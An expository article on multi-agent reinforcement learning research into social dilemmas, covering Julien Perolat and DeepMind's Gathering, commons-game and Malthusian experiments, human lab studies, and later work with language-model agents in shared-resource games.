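# Julien Perolat and DeepMind's research on social dilemmas among learning agents

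## Who did the work, and what a sequential social dilemma is

Julien Perolat is a computer scientist who studies games and machine learning. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, he worked with Joel Leibo and others on when self-interested individuals cooperate, a question that economists and biologists had long studied using simple mathematical games. From 2017, the DeepMind researchers put learning agents into small simulated worlds where private gain conflicts with the common good, and recorded how the agents came to behave. Each agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts and collects rewards. The worlds are grids of coloured squares that hold apples, prey, walls and other agents.

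### The payoff table

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. Overfishing is a common example: each boat earns more by catching more, and if every boat does that the stock collapses. The simplest model has two players who each choose once, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs in the version known as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Player 1's payoff first in each cell:

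| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 earns more by defecting whatever Player 2 does, getting 4 instead of 3 if Player 2 cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Player 2 defects. Player 2 faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

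Four letters stand for the payoffs: R for mutual cooperation (3 in the table), P for mutual defection (1), S for cooperating with a defector (0) and T for defecting against a cooperator (4). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the paper that founded this line of research, count a table as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

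- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both greed and fear motivate a player to defect. In Chicken (R = 3, T = 4, S = 1, P = 0) only greed does, since mutual defection is the worst outcome. In Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, S = 0, P = 1) a player has no reason to exploit a cooperator, but may still defect for fear that the partner will.

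### Cooperation as something to learn

In a payoff table, cooperation is a single act that a player can choose. Leibo and colleagues objected that real cooperation extends over time, comes in degrees and often takes skill. Someone who stands aside to let a partner through a narrow corridor has to see the partner coming and move at the right moment. Each can also see some of what the other has begun to do, but neither sees everything. On this view, "cooperative" describes a whole course of behaviour, which someone may want to follow but be unable to carry out.

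The researchers studied such behaviour using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent's policy is the rule, here a neural network, that it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The agent's return is the total reward it collects in one episode, or round of play.

The formal model behind all these worlds is the partially observable Markov game. It has a set of possible states of the world and a set of actions for each player. At every step each player sees only part of the state, and all of them act at once. A transition rule then gives the probability of each possible next state, and each player receives its own reward. Player *i* learns to maximise its expected long-run payoff, counted from the start of play:

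$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \cdots\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance, and $r_{i,t}$ is the player's reward at step *t*, which depends on the state and everyone's actions at that step. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At the founding paper's default of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A payoff table is the special case with two actions and a single state that the players fully observe.

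A sequential social dilemma is a social dilemma played out over many steps in such a world. To test whether a game is one, the researchers sort policies into cooperative and defecting by some measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and leave out those that fall between two cut-off values. They then play the policies against each other and enter the average payoffs in a two-by-two table. If the four averages meet the conditions above, the game is a sequential social dilemma. The term is still used, for example in *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of such games for evaluating learning algorithms.

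### Gathering and Wolfpack

The founding paper has two games, each for two learning agents. In Gathering, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple reappears after a set delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

Each agent had a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acts at random, which lets it discover alternatives. Training then corrects the estimate $Q$ for taking action *a* in situation *s*:

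$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The correction moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The two agents learned at the same time but independently, each treating the other as part of its environment.

This is a form of self-play, in which agents train against copies of themselves or against agents trained alongside them. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, made self-play famous. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) explain that self-play is appealing because a beginner that only ever faced a grandmaster would never win, and so would never get a reward to learn from.

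Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples came back and how long a hit agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or removals were long. These differences appeared early in training, and where the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

The researchers then matched peaceful policies from the abundant worlds against aggressive ones from the scarce worlds. When the resulting payoff table was a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. The greed motive for aggression came from the chance to remove the rival and take all the apples. The fear motive came from the disadvantage of never firing back. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one has none. The tables compare only these two kinds of policy,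 and a different policy might beat both, so mutual aggression in the table need not be an equilibrium of the full game.

In Wolfpack, the two agents are wolves chasing a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius is rewarded, and the reward is larger if both are within it. A larger bonus or a wider radius led to more joint captures. The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. Sometimes they met first and hunted together, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other. Depending on the settings, the payoff tables for Wolfpack matched Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

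The paper's main claim is that two games can have the same payoff table but differ in when cooperation emerges. The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the agents but not the environments. In both games, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more, and agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less. But larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

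Leibo and colleagues attribute the reversal to how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, defecting is harder because an agent must aim at a moving rival, while picking apples hardly depends on the rival. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder because the wolves must coordinate. A payoff table does not include learning difficulty, so it could not have predicted the reversal. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing two network sizes in two games, without separately measuring how difficult each behaviour is. Wolfpack also produced a variety of payoff tables, so the two games are equivalent as tables only for some settings.

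### Describing learners and prescribing to them

Most earlier researchers on learning in Markov games took a prescriptive view. They asked what each agent should do and looked for learning rules with guarantees, such as a guarantee that play will settle at an equilibrium. Leibo and colleagues took a descriptive view and asked "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?" Perolat, Beattie and colleagues state the same aim in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017).

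When several agents learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing, so the usual guarantees for a single learner no longer apply. This is a serious defect for someone designing an algorithm, but it is part of the subject for someone modelling a society, since people also adapt to one another. The two aims also define success differently, and a descriptive experiment can succeed even if the agents ruin their shared resource.

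Perolat has also worked on the prescriptive side of the same problem. Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, designed an algorithm that cooperates with copies of itself and cannot be exploited by selfish learners. It is meant for symmetric games, in which no player has a built-in advantage, played over and over. The agents learn which joint behaviour earns the group the most and rotate the roles in it from one game to the next, so that everyone earns the same on average. They also learn how much a cheat could gain, and how low the rest of the group can hold a cheat's score. If one agent departs from the plan, the others punish it for *K* games:

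$$K = \left\lceil \frac{V^d - V^c}{V^c - V^r} \right\rceil$$

$V^d$ is the payoff for defecting, $V^c$ for cooperating and $V^r$ for being punished, and the brackets mean rounding up. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, (4 − 3) / (3 − 1) is one half, which rounds up to one, so a single round of punishment is enough. Over two rounds, a defector gets 4 + 1 = 5, while a cooperator gets 3 + 3 = 6.

The rotation matters in games where the best plan gives players unequal rewards. In one variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Jacq and colleagues tested, mutual cooperation gives each player −1, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 10 and the cooperator gets −3. Players who swap these roles each round average 3.5.

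Jacq and colleagues proved that, in repeated symmetric games, no agent can do better in the long run by switching to another learning rule while the others keep using their algorithm. In their two-player experiments, neither of two standard selfish learners scored more against the algorithm than the algorithm scored against itself. In a three-player game about dividing a cake, where a lone robber gets 0.5 and a sharer gets a third, a selfish Q-learner facing two cooperative agents learned to share.

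The method requires close coordination. Every agent must see all actions and rewards, and the group must agree on when to experiment so that nobody mistakes an experiment for cheating. The guarantee also covers only one defector at a time. *Kant-Q* (2026), a paper on a newer algorithm for symmetric games, lists the shared schedule for experiments and repeated play among the method's requirements. Jacq and colleagues note that most sequential social dilemmas have the symmetry they need, but they tested the algorithm on payoff tables and small grids and left worlds that agents see only in part to future work.

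### Perolat's part in the research

Leibo, Vinicius Zambaldi, Marc Lanctot, Janusz Marecki and Thore Graepel wrote the founding paper. Perolat was not an author, but the paper cites three of his earlier papers as examples of the prescriptive approach. He is listed first of six authors on the group's second paper of 2017, and a note marks him and Leibo as equal contributors. That paper introduced the commons game, in which apples regrow only where other apples remain nearby. He was second of nine authors, after Leibo, on *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 conference paper in which the sizes of agent populations rise and fall with their success. He is not an author of either report on Melting Pot, the test suite that grew out of this work. Author lists do not show which parts of the work were Perolat's own.

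Social dilemmas are a small part of his work. ML Anthology, an online index, lists 25 of his papers from 2015 to 2023, though it omits the Malthusian one. Only the commons paper and *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* are plainly about social dilemmas. Most of the others are about game theory, particularly computing equilibria. He began with two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and later worked on mean field games, which approximate a very large number of players as infinite.

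DeepMind's Game Theory & Multi-Agent team shows the same balance in a survey of its own research, *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022). The survey begins with equilibria and treats social dilemmas as one topic among many. It describes solving problems of cooperation between AI agents and their peers, whether other AI agents or people, as a key part of the team's motivation. Its 27 authors include Perolat but not Leibo.

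Perolat later co-founded H, a Paris startup that builds AI agents, where he led multi-agent work, according to The Decoder. He left in August 2024 with two other former DeepMind scientists. The company cited "operational differences", according to Leprince-Ringuet (2024), *Three cofounders leave French AI startup H*. Press reports and online profiles do not appear to mention a later post. Perolat also does not appear to have made any public statement on AI risk or governance, and his technical papers do not indicate his opinions on either.

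## The 2017 claim that trial and error can save a shared resource

Fisheries, pastures and groundwater are common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone out and that whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others. They renew themselves at a rate that depends on how much remains. Each user keeps what they take, while everyone shares the loss from a smaller stock, so game theory predicts that self-interested users will take too much. A user who sees the danger and holds back only leaves more for the rest. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons in 1968.

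Many communities manage to look after shared resources. Researchers such as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom usually explain this by negotiation, in which people bargain, build consensus and take disputes to local officials. Perolat and colleagues asked whether a group could manage without negotiating. Their agents cannot talk, and each learns only from its own reward. In some experiments the group still stopped ruining its resource. The researchers concluded that trial and error may be "a powerful mechanism for promoting sustainable use of the commons", and that it may sometimes suffice without advanced cognitive abilities. They added that nonhuman organisms solve such problems too.

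### The commons game

As in Gathering, agents walk around a grid and earn 1 point per apple. In Gathering an apple always comes back, but in the commons game its return depends on its neighbours. At every step, an empty apple site regrows with a probability set by the number of apples within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
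| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| more than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Thinning out a patch can slow its regrowth tenfold, and taking the last apple stops regrowth there until the next episode. The game's rules set an episode at 1,000 steps, although the paper elsewhere mentions one of 1,100.

An agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It can move in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or tag. Tagging fires a beam five squares wide that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The paper gives the beam's length as 20 squares in the appendix but as 10 for the main experiment. A hit does not change anyone's score directly, but the tagged agent loses time it could have spent harvesting, and the tagger loses time chasing and aiming.

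In the group experiments, twelve agents learned independently, each with its own small deep Q-network, as in Gathering. The researchers also trained one agent alone on a small map, and it came close to the best possible harvesting route, leaving enough apples for regrowth. An agent can therefore learn restraint with this method when it alone gets the benefit.

### Four measures of a group

One agent's return is a poor guide to how a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures of group performance. In the formulas, $N$ is the number of agents, $T$ the number of steps, $R^i$ the return of agent *i*, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average.

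Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{2N R^{\text{total}}} \sum_{i,j} \left|R^i - R^j\right|$$

$R^{\text{total}}$ is the group's total return, and the sum covers every pair of agents in both orders. Suppose four agents have returns of 10, 10, 10 and 70. The last agent differs from each of the other three by 60, and each gap counts twice, so the sum is 360. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800, and equality is 1 − 360/800 = 0.55. Equality would be 1 if all four returns were the same and 0.25 if one agent took everything.

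Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r^i_t > 0\right]$$

Here $r^i_t$ is the reward of agent *i* at step *t*. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500. If the harvest is steady until the apples run out halfway through, the figure is about 250.

Peace is the average number of agents in play at any moment:

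$$P = N - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{k_1 + k_2 + \cdots + k_T}{T}\right]$$

$k_t$ is the number of agents in time-out at step *t*. With twelve agents and no tagging, peace is 12.

### Ruin and recovery

On a large open map, the group went through three phases, which the researchers call naivety, tragedy and maturity. Naivety lasted until about episode 900. The agents wandered at random and picked up whatever apples they ran into. They left plenty for the supply to regrow, and the group collected nearly as much as it ever would. The agents soon stopped tagging because it brought no benefit.

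Meanwhile the agents were learning to head for the densest patches, and from about episode 900 they did this so well that they emptied the patches before the apples could grow back. In one recorded episode from this phase, the apples had run out by about step 500. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when moving at random.

Recovery began around episode 1,500. Agents learned that when apples were scarce, tagging a rival left more for themselves. They then gradually began tagging when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their levels before the collapse.

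More fighting led to more apples because tagging took harvesters out of the game. If agents land one hit every five steps, and each hit removes its target for 25 steps, then on average five of the twelve agents are absent and seven are harvesting. With fewer harvesters, more apples stay unpicked, and these help others regrow.

The researchers tested this by disabling the beam. The agents then often used up the apples before the episode ended, and final sustainability was considerably lower. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it also narrows the claim, because the same learners with the same rewards did not learn lasting restraint when they could not remove one another.

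The recovery is also less impressive than it sounds, since it only brought the group back to roughly what it had collected while moving at random. The early abundance came partly from the training schedule as well as from inexperience, because the researchers made agents choose every action at random at first, then gradually lowered the random share to one in ten.

### Territory and inequality

A sole owner has a reason to leave some apples unpicked, because nobody else will take them. To see whether something like ownership could emerge, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to stay in a small part of the map, drive the others out and harvest sustainably. It collected more apples than the others, who stripped the rest of the map of apples.

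In a further experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and the researchers varied the walls inside the map. One map had regions with one entrance each, another had regions with three entrances, and a third had no interior walls. A fourth had single-entrance regions, one of which was richer because its apples grew closer together. Returns were more unequal on maps where agents could more easily keep others out. On the single-entrance maps, the first agent to learn how to defend a region took most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded when the regions were equally rich, but lasted when one was richer. On the maps with three entrances per region or no interior walls, learning first gave no advantage.

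### Reading a Schelling diagram

Because a two-by-two payoff table cannot describe twelve players, Perolat and colleagues used a diagram that the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1973. It applies when everyone has the same two options and payoffs depend only on how many players choose each. Here the options are a policy that tags and one that does not.

The horizontal axis shows the number of non-taggers. Three curves show the average return of a tagger, of a non-tagger, and of all players. A player choosing whether to tag compares the first two curves for a given number of non-taggers among the others. If the tagger's curve is always higher, tagging is the better choice whatever the others do, and in equilibrium everyone tags. The third curve peaks at the mix that is best for the group.

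After 3,000 episodes, an agent always got a higher return by tagging, so the equilibrium was for everyone to tag. Yet the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag. The agents had escaped the worst of the overharvesting but now faced a social dilemma over tagging.

The incentives had also changed during training. After 500 episodes, each agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of all the others. After 3,000 episodes, once there were more than five non-taggers, each further switch helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. As with the two-player tables, a third kind of policy might do better than tagging or not tagging.

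### Cooperation, privatisation or conflict

The agents on the open map solved the problem, if solving it means that the apples last and the group's harvest recovers. Nobody programmed them to reduce their own numbers or told them that doing so would help. This is the best argument for the claim, because in most game-theoretic models the researcher writes the strategies by hand.

The result is harder to call cooperation. Cooperating in a commons normally means taking less than one could, but these agents preserved the apples by shooting one another. "Privatisation" fairly describes the experiment with a single tagger, which did look after its own territory, but no other agent could shoot, and the rest of the map ended up bare. On the open map, where every agent could shoot, "conflict" is the best word. Perolat and colleagues use it themselves, and they put "solved" in quotation marks when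 they describe how the agents reduced their effective numbers below what the environment could support.

Agents in this game also risk little by fighting. A tagged agent returns unharmed after 25 steps, and an agent that fires loses only time. People who fight over a fishing ground risk far more, so the benefits of having fewer harvesters might not outweigh the damage.

Perolat and colleagues accept that their model is reductionist. They claim only that it makes different assumptions from standard game theory and so is likely to yield different insights, not that it is more realistic. Their agents cannot bargain or reason about one another's thoughts, so if a group of them can sometimes preserve its resource, those abilities are not always necessary. This is a reasonable reply about the survival of the apples. But communities that negotiate can often share a resource without constantly driving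 one another away from it, and the open-map agents did not achieve this.

### People in the same kind of game

The commons game closely resembles a laboratory game for people. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010) had 165 participants play in groups of five. Each participant moved a figure around a grid to collect tokens worth 2 cents each. Tokens regrew faster where more of them remained. A round lasted four minutes and began with 210 tokens. A greedy group could collect only a few more than that, while the best strategy yielded about 665.

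When participants could neither talk nor punish, they exhausted the resource in about 90 seconds, and even faster in the second and third rounds. Experience alone therefore made things worse, as it did for the agents at first. But participants had only three rounds of practice, while the agents needed 1,500 episodes before their harvest began to recover, so the experiment does not rule out a later recovery among people.

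When participants could chat by text before each round, they harvested more slowly and earned significantly more, and the benefit persisted after the chat ended. Fines did not help on their own. A participant could give up one token to fine someone else two, but without communication, fined participants behaved no differently from the others. The researchers suggest that a fine without an explanation is hard to interpret.

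The beam removes its target for 25 steps, so it protects the resource even if the target learns nothing. A fined player goes on harvesting, so a fine protects the resource only if it changes someone's behaviour. Perolat and colleagues defend the beam as more realistic because it acts within the game and not just on the score, and that choice also made the recovery in their experiment possible.

The human evidence on territories supports the claim less than it may seem. Perolat and colleagues write that territories "emerged spontaneously" in an earlier experiment by Janssen and Ostrom (2008), *TURFS in the lab*. Participants did divide up the space, but after talking face to face. Without communication, they depleted the resource rapidly every time. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) let participants pay to change from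 open access to private property, and half of them did. People in both experiments established property through agreements or formal rules, whereas the lone tagger took its territory by force.

### Later experiments with learning agents

*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) casts doubt on how reliably the recovery occurs. The paper recreated the game with ten agents that learned independently with deep Q-networks and had a time-out beam. Without any further mechanism, the average return peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50, while sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260. Neither recovered, although training continued for more than 5,000 episodes. Unlike in the original setup, the agents could see only five squares in each direction, which may have made rivals harder to hunt. Still, the results are averages over ten runs and suggest that the third phase depends on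 the details of the game.

Wu and Silva then gave agents reputations. An agent's reputation fell if it ate one of the last two apples in view or tagged an agent with a good reputation, and rose if it left a scarce apple uneaten. Each agent's reputation counted towards its reward. Average returns rose above 110, and the group became more peaceful and more sustainable. The agents still learned by trial and error, but the researchers had decided what counted as good behaviour and rewarded it.

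*SocialJax* also found that trial and error worked well in Commons Harvest, a later version of the game, once agents were rewarded for one another's success. On an open map, agents scored 67 when they learned only from their own rewards, 70 when another agent's apple counted a quarter as much as their own, 283 when it counted half as much, and 420 when all rewards were shared equally.

Learning can also shape how an institution manages a resource. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), researchers trained a planner that divided a common pool among human players. The planner learned to be more generous when resources were plentiful and to give defectors less for a time, and the players sustained the pool. This supports a broader role for trial and error, but the 2017 agents had no central planner.

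### Language models in shared-resource games

Language models can read the rules of a game and reason about the future, so one might expect them to do better than small Q-networks. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in a game derived from the commons game. Five copies of a model shared an orchard for up to 400 steps and played five rounds on the same map. They could not talk to one another, but each kept notes from round to round.

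Every team ate its last apple before a round was over. Claude Opus 5.5 did best by waiting for apples to regrow, and its orchard lasted longest in the second round. From the third round on, almost all of its copies concluded that restraint was pointless because the others took the apples anyway. One wrote that "saving apples for regrowth rarely pays". In a team of five different models, Claude Opus 5.5 also gave up restraint, and the orchard disappeared as quickly as it did for the weaker models' own teams. The most restrained model therefore learned from experience to overharvest. However, five rounds of note-taking are a much shorter trial than thousands of training episodes, and the researchers tested each model on only three versions of the game.

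Models that can talk to each other have sometimes done better. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, five agents share a lake for twelve months. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons, so the group can safely take 50 tons from a full lake. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups in the original study failed to preserve the resource.

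Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the study and found that large models such as GPT-4-turbo could sustain the fishery. Smaller models failed unless the prompt spelled out what would happen if everyone took too much. In mixed groups, strong models led weaker ones to behave more sustainably, the opposite of what happened in the orchard game, where agents couldn't talk. The games and models differ in too many ways to attribute this contrast to conversation alone, but it matches the human experiments.

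Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied trial and error in a population. They had three language models write strategies for a simple resource game, with instructions either to be selfish or to serve the group. Then they simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of more successful users. In groups of four, the population's welfare ended up at 91% on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. In groups of 64 it ended up at 15%, and about four-fifths of users had chosen selfish instructions. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of restrained players, whose high earnings lead others to copy them. In a large group, a few selfish players are almost always present, and they earn more than the restrained players around them.

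## The 2019 claim that population pressure drives exploration and specialisation

In the commons game, the harvest recovered after tagging cut the number of active harvesters. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, success instead increases a group's numbers. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. Leibo and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, which they claim helps agents discover better behaviour and divide labour among themselves.

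### The argument

Reinforcement learning is good at refining behaviour that already brings some reward, but poor at finding behaviour the agent has never tried. An agent can get stuck in a local optimum, where every small change to its policy makes it worse, even though a very different policy would be much better. Designers usually address this by adding an intrinsic motivation such as curiosity, which gives the agent extra reward for reaching new or surprising situations.

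Leibo and colleagues propose that crowding can also drive exploration. When a policy works well, the number of agents using it grows. The newcomers compete for the same resources, so the policy yields less reward, and the agents must find a better one to keep their reward at its old level. If they succeed, their numbers rise again. Each agent only does what seems to yield the most reward, but the best choice keeps changing as the population grows. The researchers call this "exploration by exploitation".

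Leibo and colleagues' main example is the spread of *Homo sapiens* from Africa to almost every habitat on land by about 14,500 years ago. People learned to find water in the Australian desert and to hunt seals under Arctic ice. The researchers cite evidence that climate change and growing populations drove this migration, and write that there is no evidence that curiosity played a role. But curiosity would leave few archaeological traces, so the lack of traces is only weak evidence against it. The example makes it plausible that population pressure causes innovation, and the researchers then tested this idea in simulation.

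### How the algorithm works

A species is a set of individuals that share one policy network, and an island is one copy of the world in which some of them meet. All islands in these experiments have the same game. The algorithm runs on two timescales. On the fast one, individuals act step by step within an episode. On the slow one, which advances once per episode, each species changes how it spreads its members over the islands:

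1. Each species has a probability for each island. The algorithm uses these probabilities to draw an island for every individual.
2. The individuals on each island play one episode together.
3. The algorithm trains each species' network on the experience of all its members, so crowded islands contribute the most.
4. It calculates the species' fitness on each island, which is the average return of its members there, or zero if it had none.
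5. It raises the probabilities of islands where the species did well and lowers the others.

The probabilities come from a softmax, a formula that turns any list of weights into shares that add up to one. If a species gives island *i* the weight $w_i$, the island's share is:

$$\mu_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

After each episode, the algorithm updates the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \sum_i \nabla_w \mu_i \left(\phi_i - \eta \log \mu_i\right)$$

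Here $\phi_i$ is the species' fitness on island *i*, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\nabla_w \mu_i$ is the direction in which the weights must move to raise that island's share. Working out the gradient gives a simpler rule for each weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\mu_i\left(f_i - \bar f\right), \qquad f_i = \phi_i - \eta \log \mu_i, \qquad \bar f = \sum_j \mu_j f_j$$

An island's weight therefore rises if its adjusted fitness $f_i$ is above the species' average. The term $-\eta \log \mu_i$ is a bonus that grows as an island's share shrinks, which keeps some members of the species on less successful islands.

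Suppose a species has 960 individuals and two islands with equal weights. Its fitness is 10 on the first island and 6 on the second, so the average is 8. The two bonuses are equal, so they cancel out. With a step size of 0.1, the first island's weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 0.1, and the second's falls by 0.1. The first island's share becomes 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 0.55, so its expected population rises from 480 to about 528.

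If fitness stayed at 10 and 6, the shares would keep moving until $f_i$ was the same on both islands. Setting $\phi_i - \eta \log \mu_i$ equal to a constant and solving for the share gives:

$$\mu_i \propto e^{\phi_i/\eta}$$

With $\eta$ = 1.5, the first island would end up with 898 individuals and the second with 62, a ratio of about 14 to 1. In a real run, fitness on the first island would usually fall as it filled up, so the final split would be less extreme.

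The update increases average fitness plus $\eta$ times the entropy of the shares, which is highest when the species is spread evenly. Leibo and colleagues call this sum a loss to be minimised, but their update formula maximises it.

Natural populations can grow exponentially, but a computer can simulate only a limited number of agents. The method therefore keeps the total size of each species fixed, so one island can gain individuals only if others lose them. For this reason, Leibo and colleagues describe it as a model of migration.

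The method is less Malthusian than its name suggests. A species that improves by the same amount on every island gains no individuals, because the update depends only on differences between islands. A successful species also cannot outgrow the others overall. The designer sets the average number of individuals per island, which is always 16 if there are 960 individuals and 60 islands.

### Clamity, a game with a tempting mistake

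In the Clamity game, each agent is a clam larva that can swim until it decides to settle, after which it cannot move for the rest of the episode. Its shell grows, and it filters food at a rate proportional to the shell's size. Richer food lies in patches more than ten steps from the start. An agent sees only seven squares in each direction, so it cannot see the patches at first. The best plan is to swim to a patch and settle there.

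An agent trained alone learns to settle in open water immediately, even though finding a patch would bring more reward. If it settles at step *t* of a 250-step episode, its return is roughly (250 − *t*) times the rate of reward, so settling a step earlier always increases the return slightly. To find a patch, it would have to swim in one direction for several steps, giving up food and seeing no change around it.

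The larvae in a group start close together, and clams whose shells touch get no food. Agents therefore benefit from swimming away from one another, and if the group is large enough, some reach the patches.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents mainly on shared islands but scored them on single-player islands. Agents from the Malthusian runs learned to swim to a patch and kept doing so. Two kinds of solitary learner failed to learn this. The first had the same settings but trained on 32 single-player islands. The second also had an intrinsic curiosity module, which predicts a compressed version of the agent's next observation and rewards the agent when the prediction is wrong. This agent sometimes came across a patch, especially early in training, but too rarely to affect its smoothed score.

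The module was among the best curiosity methods of the time, so it was a strong baseline. But the game may favour crowding over curiosity. Open water looks the same from one step to the next and offers few surprises, while agents that spread out to avoid each other are already heading towards the patches. The experiment shows that competition can replace curiosity in such a world, but not that it works better in general.

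### How much comes from crowding alone

In most Malthusian runs, the best islands ended up with about 32 individuals, so Leibo and colleagues also trained agents on a single island that always had 32. These agents found the patches too, but less consistently, and their score eventually fell back to the level reached by settling at once. Crowding alone was enough for agents to discover the patches. A changing population size may have made the discovery more reliable and kept the agents from forgetting it.

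Even this smaller benefit is uncertain, because the two set-ups differed in other ways. The Malthusian runs had 960 individuals on several islands, so each network could learn from crowded and sparsely populated islands at the same time. That variety might have steadied learning even if success had no effect on population sizes. A run that changed population sizes at random would have tested this, but the researchers did not report one. Still, they knew to try a group size of 32 only because the Malthusian runs had settled there, and finding a useful group size automatically is a practical advantage.

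Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Neural MMO*, that crowding encourages exploration. Their agents searched for food and water, could fight, and earned 1 point for every step they stayed alive. New agents kept arriving until the population reached a cap, however well the existing ones were doing. On a fixed map, agents explored more of the world when the cap was higher. On randomly generated maps, groups of all sizes explored well, so the effect of population size was harder to see.

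Suarez and colleagues also put agents trained under different population caps into the same world. Those from larger populations always survived longer, although these populations had more separate networks, which may have helped. The researchers call competition a "curriculum magnifier", meaning that it leads to complex behaviour only if the world has something complex to learn. This applies to Clamity too, where agents benefit from spreading out because the designers put patches at a distance.

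### Allelopathy and the division of labour

The second part of the claim is that population dynamics help agents specialise. In the Allelopathy game, agents eat two types of shrub, and each type suppresses nearby growth of the other. An agent earns more per shrub the longer it sticks to one type, but its reward returns to 1 when it switches. If the reward rises by 1 each time, as the game's figures suggest, eating 20 shrubs of one type earns 210 points, while alternating between types earns 20. Specialists also help each other, because an agent that eats only one type makes room for the other type to grow.

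In the unbiased version, the two types are equally common and equally valuable. In the biased version, type A is much more common, but its reward is capped at 8 per shrub, while the reward for type B can reach 250. Leibo and colleagues consider only the biased version a social dilemma. Specialists in B get more reward than specialists in A, but both do better when the other is present, so some agents have to specialise in A for less reward.

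This is a looser sense of "social dilemma" than in the founding paper of 2017. If eating A counts as cooperation, the 2017 definition requires two A-eaters to earn more in total than an A-eater and a B-eater together. But by the researchers' description, the mixed pair earns more.

The main experiment compared one species of 960 individuals with four species of 240 each, both on 60 islands. The four species earned more than the single species in both versions of the game, in total and per individual. The largest island populations ended up the same size in both cases, but grew more slowly with four species. These results come from the best island at each point in training, though the researchers also show individual islands with consistent results.

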